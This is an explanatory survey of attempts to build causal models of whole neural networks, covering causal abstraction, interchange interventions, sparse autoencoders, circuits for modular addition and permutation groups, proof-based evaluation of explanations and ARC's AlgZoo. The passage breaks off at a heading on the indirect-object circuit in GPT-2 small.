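# Causal models of entire neural networks: how far the attempts have got and what stands in the way

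## What a causal model of a whole network would have to do

A neural network is a large calculation whose constants, called weights, are set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Engineers can inspect every number in a trained network, but they usually cannot say how it does its job. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computation between input and output. Most of their findings cover only a fragment of a network, such as a single behaviour or the handling of one kind of sentence. No large network has a causal model of the whole. Such a model would set out what depends on what throughout the network, briefly enough for a person to read, and would correctly predict what the network does when someone changes a value inside it.

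Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list is called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads carry information between token positions, and then a block of neurons (units that each output a single number) processes each position separately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the two steps as $h' = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ and $h_\ell = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h')$, where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and MLP is the block of neurons. The stream at any depth is therefore the token's original list plus everything the layers have added so far. At the end, the network converts the stream into a score for every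 possible next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study, has 12 layers, a stream 768 numbers wide and about 124 million weights.

### The network is already an exact causal model

A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each from others, and it predicts what happens when a variable is forced to a new value. By that definition, a transformer is already a causal model of itself. Its variables are its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, and its weights supply the rules. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat a network's computation graph as its full causal graph for this reason, but add that it is too large to read directly. This model's predictions are always correct because the model is the network itself. If we force a neuron to 3.2 and run the remaining layers, the output is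 the correct prediction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, grant that in this sense "we already know all the low-level causal facts".

Understanding is still missing, and it is harder to define than accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a physicist who knows every particle and force perfectly and can move any atom at will. They tie understanding to compression. A good explanation is a short description that lets someone regenerate the observations and predict new ones. Being short isn't enough, since a zip file is also short but people learn little from looking at one. They also want the explanation to be "runnable", meaning pseudocode that a programmer could turn into a working program.

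The other extreme is a model with only inputs and outputs. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) call this the trivial model in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Its outputs always match the network's, but it doesn't explain how the network produces them. Both extremes are perfectly accurate but useless, and the open question is whether a readable model between them can stay correct under intervention.

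### Interventions and the matching condition

Intervening on a causal model means replacing the rule for some variable with a constant. In a network, this means setting an internal value by hand and letting the rest of the computation run. The crudest kind of intervention is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. As in a lesion study in neuroscience, if the output suffers, the part mattered, but this does not show what the part stood for. Geiger and colleagues observe that an ablation can test whether a network uses a concept but does not characterise how. Zeros and averages pose a further problem because the part may never take those values in normal operation, so the damage may come from pushing the network into a state it would never otherwise reach.

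An interchange intervention avoids much of this. The experimenter runs the network on a second input, often called the source, and records the value of the part being studied. The experimenter then runs the network on the original input, called the base, with that part set to the recorded value. Because a real input produced the value, the experimenter can use a hypothesis about what the part represents to work out exactly what the value should mean and therefore what the network should output.

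Causal abstraction is the relation between a network and a simpler causal model when matching interventions on both have matching effects. To state it, call the network $L$ (low-level) and the simpler model $H$ (high-level). An alignment gives each variable of $H$ its own group of activations in $L$, with no overlaps, together with a function that translates the state of the group into a value of the variable. Activations that belong to no group go into a discard pile. The alignment yields two translations: $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the model, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the model. Write $\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)$ for the state the network ends up in after intervention $i$. Then $H$ is an abstraction of $L$ when, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ translates,

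$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the simple model. Assembly code has this relationship to the hardware that executes it. The code leaves out what the individual bits of memory are doing, but it is exactly right about what it does describe.

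Geiger and colleagues check the condition in full on a tiny network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes two pairs of shapes and should answer True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed model has two intermediate variables, which record whether each pair matches. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. The network and the model agree on all of them.

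The exact condition is usually too strict for trained networks, because a single failure violates it. Researchers usually replace it with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output. They use it to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation reproduces what the network does, including under interventions. The definition doesn't specify which swaps to try, so the number depends on the experimenter's choice.

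### A worked example

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard illustration. A network receives three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and returns their sum. One hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ and then $S + z$, as a person might, and that a particular unit inside the network holds $S$.

If the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 7), $S$ is 9 on the source. If the proposal is right, swapping the unit's value from the source into the base run should give 9 + 3 = 12. But if the unit holds $x + z$ and the network adds $y$ afterwards, the swapped value is 4 + 7 = 11 and the network returns 11 + 2 = 13. The proposal is then wrong, but ordinary testing could not have exposed the error, because both ways of adding give the right sum every time.

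| What is run | Proposed model, S = x + y | Network whose unit holds x + z |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3), no intervention | 6 | 6 |
| (4, 5, 7), no intervention | 16 | 16 |
| (1, 2, 3) with the unit's value from (4, 5, 7) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| (1, 2, 3) with the unit's value from (4, 5, 6) | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

The last row uses the 2021 paper's example pair of inputs, which cannot distinguish the two hypotheses. With a base $(x, y, z)$ and a source $(x', y', z')$, the two answers differ by $(y' - z') - (y - z)$, which is zero whenever $y - z$ is the same in both inputs. For digits drawn at random, this happens in 6.7 per cent of pairs. A single successful swap is therefore weak evidence, so the 2021 paper requires agreement on every pair, which for three digits means a million pairs.

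The problem also arises outside invented networks. *Certifying Interventional Agreement* examines networks that process images, in which rival causal models fit the observed behaviour equally well.

*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) reports that the intended model nevertheless mispredicted 52 per cent of the interventions that changed at most two variables.

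Pîslar and colleagues tested the adding example on a real transformer. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, then searched the residual stream after each layer for a part that behaved like $x$, like $x + y$, and so on. They could find each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, none of the partial sums fitted well. $x + y$ fitted better than $x + z$ or $y + z$, probably because attention in GPT-2 covers only the current and earlier positions, so the network has access to $x$ but not $z$ when it processes $y$. They conclude that the same layer represents different quantities for different inputs, so no single tidy procedure of the kind a person would write down describes it.

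Passing the swap test is also not enough, since more than one model may pass. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them is unrestricted.

### Choosing the variables

The adding example starts with a unit that has already been identified. In a real network somebody has to find that unit, and single neurons, the obvious candidates, are often the wrong ones. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a minimal example in which two inputs, each 0 or 1, feed two neurons that store them in a coordinate system tilted by 20 degrees. When only the first input is on, the neurons' values are 0.94 and −0.34; when only the second is on, they are 0.34 and 0.94. Each neuron mixes the two inputs, but the pair together preserves both exactly, and rotating the axes back by 20 degrees separates them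 again.

A rotation doesn't change the number of axes. Under the superposition hypothesis, that leaves too few, because a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. (A feature is a property of the input or of the model's reasoning that the network represents internally.) For instance, three features can share two neurons if they point in directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, a reading along either of the others gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works tolerably as long as few features are active together, but each neuron responds to several unrelated things, and no choice of two axes can separate the three features.

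Neurons that respond to unrelated things are common in language models. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still only a hypothesis about why this happens, because such neurons can also arise in a network that has no more features than neurons.

The standard tool for finding features under this hypothesis is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ that is almost entirely zeros. Its decoder $D$ then rebuilds $h$ by adding up one direction for each entry that is not zero. Training minimises, on average over a large body of text,

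$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the term with $\lambda$ penalises the use of many features at once. A person or another language model then looks at the passages that activate each feature most strongly and labels it, for example as "French text". Researchers have used such dictionaries to find millions of features, many of them far easier to interpret than neurons, and have changed models' behaviour by turning some of them up or down.

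These variables pose three problems for a causal model, however. The reconstruction is approximate, so part of each activation belongs to no feature, yet later layers still use that part. Features can also duplicate or absorb one another. Finally, the method assumes much of what it is meant to discover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that recovering unknown features requires assumptions about their format and sparsity, and about whether the data can identify them at all.

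The features can also be unstable. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the 20 most active features before and after a paraphrase. In the worst-affected layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 0.27 between the two sets (shared features divided by all features in either set), or eight or nine shared features. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the figure was 0.62. Some of this instability may come from the language model's computation rather than the autoencoders, because the model itself changed its predicted next word on 21 per cent of the one-word paraphrases.

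### What "complete" could mean

Even with good variables, people can mean different things by a complete causal model, partly because they differ on which inputs it must cover. The exact matching condition must hold for every translated intervention, while an experiment samples from some distribution, such as sentences from the web or sums of three small numbers. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts, too many to enumerate, unlike 81 arrangements of shapes.

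A causal model may also be right about some inputs and wrong about others, and an average does not show which. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, therefore split the inputs into a region that an interpretation explains well and a region that it does not. Pîslar and colleagues go further and assign different inputs to different causal models, with the trivial model taking the rest. They tried this on a logic task with 64 inputs. For one of the variables they tested, no single model covered more than half the inputs when they required perfect accuracy under swaps, but a combination covered 75 per cent. When they required only 80 per cent accuracy, every model covered every input, so how much of the task a model explained depended on how much error they allowed.

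Error can be measured as an average or a worst case, and the two may differ enormously. *The Ball and the Box* (2026), a theoretical study of computation in superposition, describes layers whose expected fraction of errors is below 10<sup>−21</sup> but which still fail on most inputs. This is possible because the average is taken over logic gates, and with enough gates, nearly every input can cause an error in at least one of them. Ladner and Althoff use a worst-case definition, under which a stand-in for a layer counts as faithful only if it stays within a small error $\delta$ of the original for every activation in a specified set, such as all those reachable by swapping synonyms in a sentence. By that standard, the autoencoders they tested on GPT-2 did worse in later layers, arguably too badly to support an interpretation. Retraining one of them to reduce its worst-case error cut the guaranteed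 bound on its error by about 90 per cent.

A causal model of a whole network would also have to cover all of the network's behaviours. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to produce a given behaviour. It may explain well how a model picks the right name to end a sentence without explaining anything else the model can do. According to Barez and colleagues, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one particular token, and behaviour that spans many tokens remains hard to summarise.

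Completeness over parts is the hardest of these to pin down. The matching condition allows some parts of the network to be discarded, and in the hand-built shape network these include the entire second hidden layer. The causal model is still exact because its final rule accounts for whatever that layer contributes, but it does not show how the layer computes it. By contrast, dropping a part because its measured effect was small leaves an influence out of the explanation, and an influence that is negligible on the test inputs may be large on others.

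A safety argument that a network never produces some behaviour can leave out most of what the network does, but it must cover every input, including those an attacker would construct. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) explains that a single violation refutes such a claim and no finite list of passed tests establishes it. The argument must also include every part of the network that could contribute to the behaviour, or prove a limit on how much the omitted parts can contribute. Finally, the causal model's worst-case error must be smaller than the margin of safety. Suppose that, in the model, the score of a forbidden output is always at least 2 points below that of some harmless alternative. An error guaranteed to be under 1 point on each score would then be small enough. An average error of a hundredth of a point would not be enough, because the error could still be 5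 points on a rare input.

Such an argument reaches a conclusion about ordinary runs of the network, in which nobody intervenes. The model still has to be correct under intervention, because there are far too many inputs to try. The argument has to rest on a mechanism that also operates on inputs nobody has run, and interventions are the way to check that the mechanism is there. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed listing all of a model's features and reasoning from the complete list. It called this the most promising path to saying that a network will not perform certain harmful behaviours, and identified superposition as the obstacle, since nobody can yet tell when such a list is complete. Formal verification is not close to supporting such an argument either. The verifiers that Ladner and Althoff used can bound the error of a stand-in for one layer at a time, for inputs close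 to one sentence, but do not yet scale to a full model.

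## Small networks explained almost completely: modular addition and finding a maximum

Researchers should have the best chance of writing a complete causal model of a trained network when the network is so small that a computer can try every input. They have studied two such networks in detail. One adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and the other picks the largest of four numbers.

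### Adding numbers as angles

Addition modulo 113 is addition on a clock face with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do it. The network takes two numbers and an equals sign and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It has four attention heads and 512 neurons, and the sizes in the paper add up to about 226,000 weights. Training used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

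The trained network handles numbers as angles. For a frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network's first step, the embedding, supplies the sines and cosines of two angles, $u = w_k a$ and $v = w_k b$. The attention heads and neurons then combine them according to two school identities:

$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u\,\cos v - \sin u\,\sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u\,\cos v + \cos u\,\sin v$$

The output weights use another trigonometric identity to give each candidate answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for each of several frequencies $w_k$, and add these scores. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when $c$ is the right answer.

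Addition modulo 7 works like counting around a clock with seven positions. If $a = 3$ and $b = 5$, the sum is 8, and the right answer is $8 - 7 = 1$.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at frequency 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score at frequency 2 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

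A single frequency gives the correct answer the highest score, but the next-highest scores are only 0.38 lower. With 113 positions, that gap shrinks to less than 0.002. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The same wrong answer scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so adding the two waves rules it out. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, each use three or four frequencies, in different combinations.

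To test the account, they replaced or deleted pieces of the network and measured the loss, a penalty that rises as the network gives the right answer less probability. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
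| Delete everything but the five frequencies from the output scores | 0.7 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Keep only the ten patterns of neuron activity that the account needs (a sine and a cosine per frequency) | 1.2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Delete those ten patterns and keep everything else | 5.27 |

This is strong evidence that the network depends on these waves and on little else. But two of the deletions improved its performance, so the account leaves out parts of the trained network that make it worse at its task. A causal model of the actual network would also have to predict these imperfections. By that stricter measure, a sum of five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's 1.4 million output scores.

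Some parts of the network remained unexplained. For 79 neurons, a single-frequency formula accounted for less than 85 per cent of the variation, the threshold the researchers had chosen. They also did not explain the path that carries the residual stream past the neurons. Deleting this path triples or quadruples the loss, depending on the method, though the loss is tiny to begin with.

The largest gap in the explanation was how the network multiplies. The identities need products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$, and fixed weights alone cannot multiply one input by another. Nanda and colleagues traced some of the products to attention. How strongly a head attends to $a$ rather than $b$ is a combination of waves, and the head multiplies that strength by the waves it carries forward. Two heads form products this way, and the other two mainly amplify the signal. The paper also describes the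 inputs and outputs of the neuron layer, but not how the layer computes the outputs from the inputs.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, soon found what looked like a second algorithm. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which always gives every position the same weight. Constant attention can add but not multiply, yet the networks that used it also learned the task perfectly.

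They do it by averaging. Suppose we mark two numbers on a clock face and take the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so a network can get the answer by finding the line. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, hence the name. If $\mathbf{E}_a$ is the point on the circle for $a$, the midpoint is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right),$$

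and the score for answer $c$ comes out as $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$. This is the score from the angle-adding algorithm, now renamed the Clock, times a factor that shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. One circle can't tell such pairs apart, and the networks compensate by using several.

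When Zhong and colleagues cut a constant-attention network down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle, 91.4 per cent with three and all of them with six. They also blended ordinary and constant attention in different proportions and obtained networks that seemed to mix the two algorithms. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks and between 6 and 12 per cent of those with two to four layers arranged the numbers in clean circles. The rest used lines or more complicated curves, which the paper left for later study.

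Networks that did the same task equally well therefore appeared to have different causal models. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the apparent difference between Clock and Pizza is mostly not real. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues had compared, and examined all the neurons of one frequency as a group. The signals entering those neurons form a filled disc, the shape that averaging produces, whereas under the Clock account they would form a circle with one point for each sum. Two dimensions capture more than 99 per cent of the variation in the signals. The same results hold for a Clock network from Zhong and colleagues' own collection. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

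Their mathematical argument assumes that each neuron receives one wave in $a$ plus one wave in $b$, which earlier measurements support as a good approximation. Under this assumption, products formed by attention contribute little, so the multiplication has to happen in the neurons. Their experiments used modulus 59, so they did not directly re-examine the 113-position network. Still, the circles, the small set of frequencies and the final sum of cosines have held up in later work, but the earlier explanation of where the multiplication happens has not.

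McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract description that covers all these networks. It draws on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors, so the networks use a looser version of this method. Neurons of one frequency respond to a set of answers that lie close together when one steps round the circle by a fixed amount. Neurons of another frequency respond to a different set, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of random frequencies needed for the right answer to stand out clearly grows only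 with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

The unified description covers more networks partly because it is more abstract and does not specify how a particular network carries out each step. Theorists have since studied why training leads to this kind of solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why each neuron in a two-layer network settles on a single frequency, and finds that the random starting weights determine which one.

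### Rival accounts of permutation networks

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each combination. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining means performing one rearrangement after another. The order of the rearrangements can change the result, so angles on a circle are no longer enough.

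*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks generalise the Clock by turning each element into a matrix and multiplying matrices where the earlier network added angles. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same task and concluded instead that the networks sort rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks derived from a smaller group inside the large one. For example, the 24 rearrangements that send the first object to the third place form one block. A network can narrow the answer down to one element by finding which blocks contain it.

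Stander and colleagues describe their networks as completely reverse engineered, and they confirmed their theory with tests on the circuits. Chughtai and colleagues had evidence for a different account, and the two groups' experiments were evidently not enough to decide between the accounts.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use a stricter test in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They turn the explanation into a program that reads the network's weights and computes a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The explanation lets the program avoid running the network on every input. Where the explanation doesn't fit the weights, the program assumes the worst case, so a wrong explanation can make the bound low but not false. A record of the program's run, together with an argument that the program is sound, is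 a proof of the bound.

Two programs can give a lower bound on the network's accuracy without any explanation of how it works. One always returns zero, which is true but useless, and the other tries every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to get a high bound with little computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers can apply this test to an explanation however they arrived at it, and that the test favors explanations that are both accurate and simple.

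The maximum-finding network takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and returns the largest. It has one attention head, no neurons and, by the sizes given, 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, which averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy. The head attends more to larger numbers, with the attention weight multiplying by about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and then copies whatever it attends to. For the list 5, 20, 22, 3, the number 22 gets about 12 times the weight of 20, or some 92 per cent of the total. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this rarely matters because only about one list in 8,000 contains only such numbers.

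There are 16.8 million possible lists. Because of the network's design, if it is right on every shorter combination of the maximum, the last number and at most one other number from the list, it is also right on the full list. The program can therefore check triples instead of quadruples. To check only pairs, it has to use the rest of the explanation and treat attention and copying separately. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 such proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks.

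| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check triples | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Check pairs | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Check pairs, with a simplified attention pattern and direct path | 61.0% | 2 million |
| Check pairs, without separating out what barely varies | 34.9% | 2 million |

Checking triples takes about four million times less computation than running every list, and it lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. With even less computation, the bounds fall quickly. The programs in the third and fifth rows use about the same amount of computation, and their bounds differ because one draws on a better understanding of the network. Both programs add up contributions that depend on different numbers in the list. The cruder one assumes the worst case for each contribution separately, even when those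 worst cases cannot occur together. The better one avoids most of the resulting loss by using knowledge of which contributions hardly change.

Gross and colleagues also counted how many free values each proof leaves unexplained. The proof that runs the network on every list leaves about a billion, and the one that checks triples leaves about 16,000. Shorter proofs therefore generally go with more understanding. Among proofs of the same length, networks that match the explanation more closely tend to get higher bounds, though the scatter is wide.

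### Small errors that add up

Little of the fall from 95 to 70 per cent comes from missing the main mechanism. In the table of attention scores between all pairs of numbers, the pattern "attend to larger numbers" is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern. The rest looks like noise and does no harm in ordinary use.

The table of scores is the product of several weight matrices, each of which is a simple pattern plus a small remainder. A proof has to bound the combined effect of these remainders. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst way the remainders could combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee worthless. In a simpler case, one hundred errors of 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs must allow for 1. Gross and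 colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to line up. If they are right, this is a serious obstacle for larger networks, which have many more matrices and many layers for errors to pass through.

### Testing the earlier accounts

Proofs helped with the permutation dispute. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both sides had missed. The network does contain the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues described, but it uses them to rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. For $S_5$, the group of rearrangements of five objects, one such set has five vectors spaced evenly on a sphere in four dimensions, and each element of the group rearranges them. This connects the matrices to permutations and blocks of the kind Stander and colleagues saw.

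It also explains why the right answer wins. Write $x$ and $y$ for the inputs, $z$ for a candidate answer and $\rho(g)$ for the matrix of element $g$. Each circuit computes approximately

$$-\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(x^{-1} z\, y^{-1})\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[a^{\top}(b-b')\right],$$

where $b$ and $b'$ run over the set of vectors, $a$ is a fixed direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If $z$ is right, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the element that changes nothing, and its matrix leaves every vector in place. Terms in which $b$ and $b'$ are the same vector vanish because the ReLU factor is zero. For the five vectors, scaled to length 1, every remaining product $b^{\top}b'$ is −1/4, so each term raises the score. If $z$ is wrong, the matrix moves some $b'$ onto a different $b$. Their product is then 1, and the term lowers the score or, at best, contributes nothing.

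Wu and colleagues turned this into a proof that runs three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs. It guarantees at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They could get no useful bound from the two earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that the new account is more complete, but the proof leaves more than half the networks without a strong guarantee, even on a task where trying every input is easy. More recent work aims to predict as well as explain. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of modular addition to groups in general. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) sets out to compute, before training starts, where a permutation network will end up, using only the multiplication table and the way the group shuffles the inputs.

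The neurons in the modular addition network were the other open case. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied constant-attention networks with modulus 59 and found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron has a main frequency $w$ and a phase $\varphi$, which says how far its wave is shifted along. Its output weights follow a wave with twice that phase. In the limit of infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their sum becomes

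$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

The right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer. A real network has a few hundred neurons, and each acts like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. This explains what Nanda and colleagues had left unexplained, at least for constant-attention networks.

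The estimate is accurate, with a true error of 3 to 5 per cent at the four frequencies of the main network. Without running every input, Yip and colleagues could prove upper bounds on the error of 48 to 70 per cent. A bound below 100 per cent is informative, but these are more than ten times the true error because nobody has found a computationally efficient way to show how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel. The pattern also varies between networks. Of the 151 networks the team trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in all the neurons considered.

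They also found a role for the faint second wave that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency, which earlier accounts had treated as minor. These networks should follow the Pizza formula, but the Clock formula fits their final scores better, explaining 98 per cent of the variation compared with 86 per cent for Pizza. The second waves are strongest where the Pizza score is weakest, on pairs at opposite sides of the circle. Keeping only each neuron's main frequency would explain most of its activity but get the shape of the output wrong.

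### Estimating behaviour without a reader

One response to leftover noise that ruins a proof is to stop requiring proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, has done this. ARC says it is trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director says the purpose is to find mechanistic explanations of what networks do, then use them to detect and correct misalignment.

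ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of some quantity, such as a network's accuracy, deduced from the weights instead of measured on examples. The estimate is allowed to be wrong, so deducing it does not require assuming that all the errors combine in the worst possible way. People do not have to be able to read the explanation either. ARC wants an algorithm that produces such estimates for large networks, and concedes that "interpretability" may not be the right term.

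It judges the estimates in two ways. The practical test requires an estimate to be at least as accurate, for the same amount of computation, as random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts mistakes. The stricter test, surprise accounting, counts the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained or has to check one by one. A check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit to the total. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it during training.

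ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in 2026, shows that even small networks can be hard to explain completely. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The family ARC has studied longest finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks are recurrent, meaning they take in one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and handles lists of two numbers. ARC checked the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), made four comparisons (4 bits) and verified that two pairs of coefficients are almost exactly equal (about 22 bits). It used these 40 bits to deduce an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Random sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same precision. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausibly the amount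 of information that training had to supply, and counts this network as fully understood. It considers the next network, which has 32 weights and handles lists of three, more or less understood.

The next network has 432 weights and 16 neurons, handles lists of ten numbers, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could work out what five of the neurons do. Two of them, for example, always add up to the largest number so far. At each step the first becomes the sum of both old values, and the second becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. For the list 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2). Other neurons compute the maximum with one number left out, which is useful because the result differs from the overall maximum only when the missing number is the largest.

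ARC used this idea to build by hand a 22-neuron network that is 99 per cent accurate, but it could not match most of the trained network's neurons to the hand-built ones. Eleven neurons remain unexplained, most of them densely connected, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis reaches more complicated neurons. ARC has not been able to use its partial understanding to produce a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy, which is 95.3 per cent.

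A network with 226,000 weights counts as almost completely explained while one with 432 does not, partly because they were held to different standards. Nanda and colleagues never had to derive their network's accuracy from its weights with less computation than testing it would take. The tasks also differ. Modular addition has a finite set of inputs and a symmetry that mathematicians have long described with sines and cosines, so the right variables were already known. No such description is available for finding the second-largest number in a list of arbitrary real numbers, and nobody can test every list.

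ARC has issued an open challenge to estimate the accuracy of the 432-weight network as efficiently as random sampling does, and says success would be a major breakthrough. ARC regards understanding the networks in *AlgZoo* as practically a prerequisite for fully understanding a language model, because language models can easily do the same tasks. Even a method that met the challenge might not produce a readable causal model, because it could give an accurate estimate without an explanation that a person could follow.

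## One behaviour at a time: circuits in GPT-2 small

A language model has far too many possible inputs to check and no known formula for its task, so researchers have mostly explained such models one behaviour at a time. They choose a narrow behaviour and find the circuit that produces it. If they found a circuit for every behaviour and could join the circuits together, they would have a causal model of the whole network. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a speculative goal of understanding whole models "perhaps through describing all their circuits and how they compose".

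### The indirect object circuit

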